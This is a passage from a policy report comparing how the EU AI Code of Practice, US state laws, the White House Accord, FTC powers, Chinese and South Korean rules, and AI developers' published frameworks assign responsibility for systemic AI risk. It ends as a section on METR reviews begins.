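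The second way could have been much easier. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the text of Govern 2. Under Govern 2, an organisation should have accountability structures that leave the right teams and individuals "empowered, responsible, and trained" to manage AI risks. Under the first sub-item, it should also document roles and lines of communication and make them clear to staff. Govern 2 does not call for a board committee or stop a head of research from monitoring the risks of their own projects. A company could therefore have kept its safety team inside the research department and still benefited from the presumption.

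### Changes in the final round

The final text has no list of standards, so a company can now gain the presumption only by adopting the roles. The drafters explained their changes in notes to the second and third drafts, but not in the final chapter. They may have worried that the list would clash with the AI Act's own presumption of conformity. They may also have noticed that some of the listed documents required little. The final text also drops similar shortcuts through existing standards from the measures on resources and risk culture.

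Other changes made the clause less demanding. The third draft required the internal audit function to be "organisationally independent" of the executives and to follow industry best practice, such as the Institute's global standards. The final text requires only that internal assurance activities be "appropriate". Schuett's paper on internal audit had warned that senior management can capture the auditors, and organisational independence is the usual protection against this. A company whose head of internal audit depends on the chief executive for budget and bonus would have failed the third draft's independence requirement, but could argue that the arrangement is appropriate under the final text. The drafters also removed a sentence that gave the monitoring executive the support of a central risk department.

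The third draft contained a separate commitment on whistleblowers, which the final text dropped. Signatories would have promised not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and to tell workers every year about an AI Office mailbox for such reports, if one existed. The final text mentions both measures only as examples of a healthy risk culture, and the yearly notice now covers the company's own whistleblower policy instead of the mailbox.

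A few additions in the final text made the clause fit more companies. An independent council or board could now oversee risk instead of a board committee. The new example of a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" suggests that the executive who monitors risk need not be among the company's most senior officers. The lighter arrangements now also covered small mid-cap companies (SMCs), a category the Commission had defined in May 2025, after the third draft.

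The drafters also made risk owners responsible for managing the response to serious incidents, which no earlier version of the provision had assigned to anyone. They made the monitoring executive responsible for "conducting risk assessments", which created the overlap with the risk owners' duties.

### A precise rule or a flexible standard

Throughout the drafting, the choice was between a precise rule and a flexible standard. A precise rule might have read, "Every provider shall appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board." A flexible standard would tell companies to allocate responsibility suitably and let them decide how.

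A precise rule lets a company tell whether it has complied. It also lets an official check in an afternoon whether the officer exists and whom they report to, which matters when the regulator has few staff. And it leaves less room for argument after an accident, when a company has a strong incentive to describe its old arrangements as suitable. The drafters recognised these advantages, and one of their stated principles was that measures should be specific enough for providers to understand how to meet them, and hard to get around.

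But a company can obey a precise rule and achieve nothing, for instance by appointing a chief risk officer whom nobody consults. The rule may also not suit some companies. A laboratory inside a large technology group may share its parent's risk officer, who knows little about AI, while a start-up may have no executives other than its founders. And nobody yet knows which structure works best in an AI company, so a rule could lock in a poor one. Another of the drafters' principles was to recognise less burdensome alternatives that are at least as safe.

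The economics of lawmaking gives some support to the flexible approach. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation will recur often. The drafters expected the safety chapter to cover only a few providers, all organised differently, so officials could examine them individually.

Anderljung had already taken a position on this question in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), written with Schuett and three colleagues. They argued that specific rules are easier to enforce but date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommended starting with broad principles for the most advanced AI and probably moving towards rules as regulators learned more. This advice depended on regulators closely overseeing how companies apply the principles and urgently building up the capacity to do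 so. If the AI Office cannot do this, a flexible standard lets each company decide what is suitable.

The drafters combined a standard with a rule. The general duty, which includes the words "as suitable", is a standard. The presumption clause works more like a rule, and in the third draft the drafters described its contents as "specific (though not exclusive)" ways to comply.

In the final round, the drafters made the clause less like a rule by adding that companies must adopt the roles "as appropriate" for their models' risks. The third draft did not have this qualification, so a company that filled the listed roles could have been more certain that it would be presumed to comply.

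Like the final text, the earlier drafts did not require companies to name executives to the AI Office. The December draft came closest by referring to a "specific individual" in an SME's executive team, but this was only a suggested indicator, and the company could have identified the person by job title.

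## What do AI rules outside the EU require?

California, New York and South Korea have laws on the most capable AI models, but none of them makes a developer tell a regulator which executive is responsible for large-scale harm. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that came close to requiring this, but the governor vetoed it. New York enacted a similar clause and removed it before it took effect. China makes companies appoint responsible people and can fine managers personally, though the fines are for failures in data and network security. At the US federal level, six companies have made voluntary promises to the White House, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against individual executives under general consumer law.

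### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The governance duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with less revenue is therefore exempt from these duties, even if it carries out a very large training run.

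A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to DLA Piper (2025), the framework must cover, among other things, how the company responds to safety incidents, how it handles risks from using a model internally, and the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out these processes. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

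Of SB 53's framework rules, the item on internal governance comes closest to the subject of Commitment 8. A developer could meet it by writing that its chief scientist approves every release, or by describing an approval process without saying who runs it. SB 53 therefore requires developers to disclose their governance practices, but not to assign responsibility to particular people.

California's law can make a company's own allocation of responsibility binding, because large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. For example, one developer might write that a board committee reviews every release, while another writes that its leadership promotes responsible deployment. If both released a model without any review, the state's Attorney General would have a much easier case against the first. This gives developers a reason to keep their descriptions vague.

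The maximum penalty under California's Act is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. The company pays, and the Act creates no separate penalty for its executives. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million. California would have to prove at least 300 violations to reach that figure.

Enforcement also depends on the state learning of violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, criticised the Act in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) for having no systematic way to verify compliance. The group said this leaves the Attorney General to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion, but it credited the Act with holding developers to their own commitments.

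The Act's whistleblower rules depend more directly on how a company assigns responsibility, because they protect employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem by chance may not be covered, so a company that makes few people responsible for risk also limits how many of its staff are protected. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses, so directors who receive a report will find it hard to claim later that they did not know about the problem.

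### The "senior personnel" clause in SB 1047

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, in 2024. The bill dealt with responsibility in three places, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

First, developers would have had to follow their safety protocols as written and put "senior personnel" in charge of making sure that staff and contractors complied. Those people would also have monitored and reported on how the company carried out its protocol.

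An outside auditor would then have examined the company every year. The audit report would have had to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", so the auditor would probably have reported a manager with a title but no authority as a weakness. The company would have had to publish a redacted version of the report and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

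Finally, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The statement had to describe how the officer had verified compliance and which materials they had reviewed, so an officer who had read only a summary would have had to disclose that.

In the terms used for the EU rules, the bill contained a designation duty. The signature would have identified one accountable officer each year, although the company would not have had to send the Attorney General the names of its senior personnel. Earlier versions also included personal liability, since they required certification under penalty of perjury and a false statement could have been a crime. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed the criminal penalties in August 2024 after the industry objected.

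SB 1047 was less strict about independence than the EU presumption clause. It did not bar a company from designating as the responsible person its head of research or its chief technology officer, who often runs the work that creates the risk.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to implement. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee described the new bill as a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. SB 53 does not include the vetoed bill's requirements for designated personnel, a compulsory audit and a signed statement.

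### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, had a similar clause. It would have required large developers to designate a senior staff member as responsible for ensuring compliance, CIO Dive reported.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 with the clause still in it, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the Act closer to California's law.

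The amendments also removed the clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that large developers must instead publish a framework that covers their internal governance, among other things. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company will have had to comply with the original duty. Like SB 53, the amended Act requires disclosure but lets companies decide who is responsible.

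The amendments also changed the Act's scope and penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that developers are now classed as large by revenue, with a threshold of $500 million, rather than by computing power. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

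New York could still impose a designation duty, because the amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power. The department already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to appoint a chief information security officer, who must sign an annual statement on compliance together with the company's highest-ranking executive. It could propose a similar rule for AI developers, who would probably object that the legislature had considered such a duty and removed it.

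### Have federal measures displaced the state laws?

Federal action does not appear to have displaced either Act. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. The order also set up a task force to bring lawsuits and singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

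An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The White House has proposed a national framework for AI, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, based on a copy from July 2026, lists it as not yet enacted. Developers therefore have to plan for New York's January start date.

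### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI, and later White House statements list xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. The accord is voluntary, like the Seoul commitments of 2024. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

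Its text, much of which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces, describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
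2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangements. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The fourth layer corresponds to risk oversight in the EU Code, and the third to the external part of risk assurance. The second layer, a team that checks controls and gets problems fixed, resembles risk support and monitoring, but the fourth layer's reference to "internal" auditors suggests that this team may also be the audit function. If so, the same group could help fix a control and then report to the board on whether the fix was adequate.

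The accord has no real equivalent of risk ownership. Somebody has to operate the controls in the first layer, but the accord does not make any executive responsible for managing the risk or deciding whether to delay a release. A company could set up all four layers and still have a dispute over who owns the risk, like the one that kept the fictional Larkfield's model available for a weekend.

The accord goes further than the EU wording in two respects. It calls for an outside auditor in every case, while the Code calls for external assurance "as appropriate". It also calls for the board committee to be independent, which the Code's presumption clause does not require. However, the EU clause bars the monitoring executive at larger companies from running research, while the accord does not bar the head of the internal team from doing so.

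The September text had no deadlines, but the White House announced several on 3 December 2026, which are listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

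The commitment on boards is weaker. A company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance, according to the White House statement Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

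Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. They used "will" only for promises to meet regularly and develop standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who previously helped run the US government committee that reviews foreign investments, argued that government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from any enforceable agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. He also doubted that the accord would change behaviour while companies still earned more by improving their models' abilities than by making them safer.

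Others were more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The new deadlines partly answer Martin's criticism, since outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor.

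The accord divides tasks among teams, auditors and a board committee, so it would be an allocation duty if it were law. The company leaders signed it themselves, but it does not make any of them personally answerable for carrying it out.

### How the FTC can reach executives

The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that long predates AI and applies to people as well as companies. Under a test that federal courts have used since the 1980s, the FTC can obtain an order against an individual who took part in a company's unlawful practice or had the authority to control it. To obtain money from that person, it must also show that they knew of the deception, were recklessly indifferent to it or deliberately avoided finding out.

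This form of personal liability does not require the company to name anyone in advance. The FTC works out afterwards who had control, and a record of who was responsible could help it do so. For example, if a developer's framework gives its Head of Product the final decision on releases, that is evidence of that person's authority.

The agency has already used this power over a security failure. A breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, exposed the personal data of about 2.5 million customers. The FTC alleged that the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had known of security problems two years earlier and failed to fix them. Its final order of January 2023 bound Rellas as well as Drizly. If Rellas takes a senior role at another business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must ensure it has a security programme. One commissioner, Christine Wilson, objected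 to naming Rellas, arguing that the FTC was substituting its judgement for a chief executive's about what deserves attention.

An AI case could work the same way. A developer might tell customers that an independent team tests every model before release, and its chief executive might approve that statement knowing that the team skipped the latest model. The FTC could then treat the statement as deceptive and bring a case against both the developer and the executive. The accord might also matter, since a company that publicly announces an audit but never carries it out may have misled its customers.

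The power is less suited to systemic risk where nobody has made a false statement. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the people injured may never have been the company's customers, and lawyers could argue for years over whether they count as consumers. The FTC also usually cannot fine anyone for a first breach of the general ban. It can obtain an order, then seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company or individual disobeys it.

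In October 2026 the FTC began demanding testimony from individuals at AI companies. It had already demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify, and a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies, which the spokesperson did not identify, had received them too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

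The FTC may demand testimony from witnesses it never intends to sue, so a demand is not an accusation. The demands show that US officials can question executives directly without an AI law that names them, and that the agency has broad discretion over whom to question. Anthropic had warned prospective investors that it would likely remain subject to disproportionate government scrutiny.

### China's responsible persons

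Chinese law has several rules requiring companies to designate responsible people. These rules cover a wide range of companies that run networks or handle data, and at least one usually applies to AI developers.

Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to determine who is responsible for network security. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies that handle "important data", which includes data that could endanger national security or public safety if leaked, to name a responsible person and a management body. Under regulations that took effect in January 2025, this person must also belong to the company's management and have relevant expertise. The regulations entitle them to report directly to the authorities, a right the EU Code does not give chief risk officers.

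Companies that handle the personal information of at least one million people must also appoint a data protection officer and report that officer's details to the authorities.

China's algorithm rules apply most directly to AI. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. As part of registration, providers are asked to name the person responsible for algorithm security. Rules from August 2023 extended registration to generative AI services with similar influence, which in practice includes the main public chatbots.

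Personal liability comes from the underlying laws, which allow regulators to fine the managers and other staff "directly responsible" for a breach. Whether someone is directly responsible depends on what they did. The designated officer is an obvious candidate, but others can be fined too. When the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for data violations in July 2022, it also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised that law's maximum fine for individuals to 1 million yuan.

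These duties only partly overlap with systemic risk. A network security officer must prevent attackers from stealing a model, and an algorithm security officer must deal with unlawful content. Neither role clearly includes checking whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The registration rules apply to services for the public, so unlike California's framework duty, they don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

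### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. For AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold close to California's, companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act's implementing decree narrows this group to systems that also use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

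The duty concerns the company's risk management as a whole. A developer needs people to carry it out, but the Act does not list their responsibilities or require the developer to report who they are, so this part of the Act contains none of the three kinds of rule.

The Act does require foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative if they have no address or office in South Korea and exceed set levels of revenue or users. They must report the appointment to the ministry. The representative submits the company's safety results and deals with officials on its behalf.

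A company could appoint a law firm in Seoul as its representative while its researchers and executives all work in California. If the representative breaks the Act, the law treats the breach as the company's own. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the Act's first year.

### The rules compared

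| Instrument | Kind of duty | Who must be identified | To whom | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None of the three; disclosure of governance practices | Nobody | Framework goes to the public | Up to $1 million per violation, for the company | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Designation | Senior personnel; an officer who signs the annual statement | Auditor; Attorney General | Civil penalties for the developer | Vetoed in September 2024 |
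| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | Designation | Senior personnel responsible for compliance | No duty to send names to a regulator | Up to $10 million, then $30 million, for the company | Replaced before it took effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | None of the three; disclosure of governance practices | Nobody, unless the regulator adds a rule | Framework goes to the public | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the company | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
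| White House Accord | Allocation, but voluntary | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody specified | None | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| US ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Personal liability | Nobody in advance | Not applicable | Orders against companies and individuals; penalties for disobeying them | In force; FTC inquiry into AI companies under way |
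| China's network and data security laws | Designation and personal liability | People responsible for network security, important data and personal information | Authorities, for personal information officers | Fines for companies and for directly responsible individuals | In force |
| China's algorithm registration | Designation | Person responsible for algorithm security | Cyberspace Administration | Warnings and fines; personal liability under the underlying laws | In force |
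| South Korea's AI Basic Act, high-compute systems | None of the three; company-wide risk management | Nobody | Results go to the Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won for disobeying a corrective order | In force; fines suspended |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, foreign companies | Designation | Domestic representative | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won | In force; fines suspended |

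## How have AI developers carried out the EU requirement?

Most of the largest American AI developers have signed the Code's safety chapter, and several have published documents about how they manage systemic risk. These documents usually identify the board or committee that oversees the work, but seldom the executives who own the risk or the people who independently check the whole arrangement. The companies may still have filled those roles and described them in their full Frameworks, which signatories give only to the AI Office.

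### Who has signed the safety chapter

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission lists xAI separately because xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so xAI has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

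The list of signatories has become a little shorter since the Code began. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. All the large developers it named as signatories were still on the list a year later.

Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so Commitment 8 requires little of them. Providers that neither have nor plan such a model can choose whether to sign the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The public list does not show which of the smaller companies signed that chapter.

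Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either. Article 55 still applies to any of these companies that puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, but Commitment 8 does not. Meta could in principle test its models thoroughly and report incidents on time without recording which executive was responsible.

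Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to help them apply the Code consistently.

### OpenAI

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, as both its framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its EU Framework. Under the document, the board of directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is the provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". An American company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with the Californian law.

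OpenAI's section on allocating responsibility fits on one page and assigns nobody to risk ownership, support and monitoring, or assurance. It mentions legal and compliance reviews and internal governance practices that cover the whole life of a model, then refers readers to an appendix of OpenAI's older voluntary policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, describes how the company decides on safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. "OpenAI Leadership" accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

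OpenAI does not match these roles to the EU categories itself. The Advisory Group's work resembles support and monitoring, and the leadership looks like the risk owner because it can release a model or hold it back. But the match is incomplete. "Leadership" could mean the chief executive or a dozen people. The Code's presumption clause calls for a monitoring executive who does not run research or products, and a cross-functional group may not include one.

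OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists several senior roles in its section on amending the document. The general counsel, the executives in charge of compliance and information security, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the Advisory Group and the executive leadership may all propose changes. OpenAI's lawyers run the process, and material changes go to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An outsider cannot tell from the framework which executive has to stop a release when the risk is too high.

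Under the Code, risk owners manage the response to serious incidents. OpenAI describes an incident plan and teams that investigate and contain incidents, but it does not identify the executive in charge.

The outside audits that OpenAI describes concern information security. An auditor can confirm that the company controls access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without examining the quality of its tests for biological risk. Assurance in the Code's sense also covers the quality of those tests.

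On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), an account of how its practices match the EU rules. OpenAI presented its two frameworks as a guide to practical decisions on risk assessment, safeguards, model reporting, security, incident response, expert input and updates. That list does not include the allocation of responsibility, and the account identifies no person or body for any of the four responsibilities. Much of it covers other matters, such as labelling AI-generated content and giving European cyber defenders access to advanced models. Because it was a short statement for a general audience, the omission is weak evidence about OpenAI's internal arrangements.

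### Anthropic

Anthropic also keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary, contains a good deal about who does what, but the compliance framework may divide the work differently.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July gives the central role to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer approves releases, oversees the policy, interprets it in doubtful cases, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources and handles reports that someone has broken the policy.

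These duties seem to mix risk ownership with support and monitoring. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. If the same person holds both jobs, and the science job includes running research, Anthropic could not rely on this officer as the independent monitor in the presumption clause. It would have to give that task to another executive or defend its structure under the general duty.

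The policy limits the officer's control over complaints. Staff can report a possible breach to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all these reports, including unfounded ones, and prompt notice of any proven breach that poses a material safety risk.

Oversight involves the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Both receive the company's Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and which Anthropic says it publishes every three to six months. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by how little its model adds to the risk that other developers already create, both bodies must approve, according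 to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analysed the February 2026 version of the policy.

Anthropic promises regular internal reviews and, about once a year, a review by an outside party. The outside review covers only procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report reached the board on time without asking whether its conclusions were correct.

A different kind of external review examines the substance of a Risk Report. Anthropic must commission one if a model could fully replace the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research, but only when the public version of the report omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review at other times, and it approves the choice of reviewer. Reviewers may not have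 a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report with almost nothing removed and are asked to publish their comments within 30 days. This kind of review comes closer to the Code's idea of assurance, but outside those cases Anthropic is only working towards making it a regular practice.

### Google, xAI and the other developers

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared several developers' published frameworks with the wording of Commitment 8 in late 2025. It is a useful guide to companies whose documents are vaguer than Anthropic's, though some may have issued new versions since.

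The Institute found several responsible councils at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, but no responsible individual. Under version 2.0 of Google's framework, which the company had replaced with version 3.0 in September 2025, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the plan for dealing with a model that reaches an alert threshold. Google gave as examples its AGI Safety Council, Responsibility and Safety Council, and Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the company carries out the framework.

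The wording the Institute quoted contains a list of examples but no rule for deciding which council has to act. If a model turned out to be unexpectedly good at planning cyberattacks, for example, the AGI Safety Council might think the matter belonged to Trust and Compliance. Google may well have an internal rule for such cases. It is also unclear whether councils of this kind are independent enough to count as overseers under the Code, since company executives may sit on them.

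xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 had the opposite pattern. The company designated "risk owners", who were responsible for reducing the risks they had been given. The Institute found no body that oversaw them, nobody who supported and monitored them, and no mention of internal or external audit. On paper, then, xAI had covered the responsibility that other developers tended to leave vague and omitted the other three.

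Meta, which has not signed, left the decision to release a model to a "leadership team" whose members it did not identify. Research and product teams reviewed the assessments first. The Institute found no public safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. Z.ai reported 20 to 30 technical staff in its safety teams but preferred not to say what each team was for.

The Institute did not examine Microsoft, Amazon or Mistral. Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025, five months before the Code was final. Under Microsoft's framework, the executives responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, made the final decision on release. The framework was subject to internal audit and board oversight. Amazon's framework required the testing team to report dangerous results to the senior vice-president in charge of developing the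 model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Both companies may have changed these arrangements since signing the Code.

### The allocations compared

In the table, "not stated publicly" means that the public document does not identify anyone as holding the responsibility. "Not checked" means that the Institute's comparison did not cover the point, and it implies nothing about the company. No entry is marked "absent", which would mean that the company had given the responsibility to nobody, because a public document can almost never show that.

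| Company and document | Risk oversight | Risk ownership | Risk support and monitoring | Risk assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | Not stated publicly | Not stated publicly; the Safety Advisory Group does similar work | Not stated publicly; outside audits cover security |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 (voluntary) | Board, with briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Unclear; the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions | Responsible Scaling Officer, in part | Internal review by unspecified staff; outside review of procedure about once a year |
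| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google DeepMind, frameworks of 2025 | Internal councils, given as examples | Not checked | AGI Safety Council reviews how the framework is carried out | Not stated publicly |
| xAI, risk management framework, August 2025 | Not stated publicly | Designated risk owners | Not stated publicly | Not stated publicly |
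| Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, current frameworks | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta, framework of July 2025 (not a signatory) | Leadership team, members not identified | Not checked | Not stated publicly | Not stated publicly |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (not signatories) | No public framework in late 2025 | No public framework | No public framework | No public framework |

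The reports that companies publish with new models give some evidence that the listed roles are in use. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and concluded that one version had reached the company's "High" capability level and so needed extra safeguards. The company's Preparedness Team compiled the report on those safeguards. Anthropic recorded that its Responsible Scaling Officer had overseen the decision that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not need a full capability assessment. Both examples come from these reports, as cited in the Institute's comparison.

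### What the public and the AI Office can see

A blank in the table can mean that the company has nobody in the role or that it has not published the information. The AI Office can check the unredacted Framework to find out which. Under Measure 10.2, the public is entitled to a summary at most, and only where publishing it is necessary for managing systemic risk. A company can easily leave the allocation of responsibility out of a summary, because it can argue that outsiders do not need an executive's job title to protect themselves.

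California's SB 53 has probably done more than the Code to make these documents public, because it requires large developers to publish a framework even if publication would not reduce any risk. But SB 53 does not list the four responsibilities, so a framework can comply with it and still omit three of them.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has written a sample framework for a fictional developer and put it in the public domain, so a company that wanted to publish more could copy it. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, last updated in November 2025, draws mainly on the EU chapter. Its section on responsibility covers oversight, ownership, support and assurance, as well as resources, risk culture and readiness for serious incidents. A key shows which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which METR added.

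METR warns that it does not consider the sample state of the art and would not recommend it if no regulation required such a document. A developer could also quickly insert its own job titles and have a complete allocation on paper. The AI Office would then need to check whether the people in those jobs had the authority and staff that the document described.

More detailed frameworks might still leave important decisions unexplained. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a provider can satisfy the Code while disclosing little, because the provider decides what is relevant. In one example, OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do if someone tried to misuse it. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, which could mean it was either unwilling or unable to do it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes at the task, preferring to overestimate the danger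 rather than miss it.

Martino Lena considers that choice defensible, but objects that OpenAI had no duty to present it as a choice rather than as part of the method. If outsiders cannot tell that a decision was made, they have no basis for holding anyone responsible for it. Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers have to make such judgements, and that providers record their decisions and reasons against it. This record would make Commitment 8 more useful, because an official could match each decision to the person whose job it was to make it.

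### What the people in charge could see

Assigning responsibility also fails if the people responsible have poor information. METR published two relevant reviews in October 2026, one about OpenAI and one about Anthropic.

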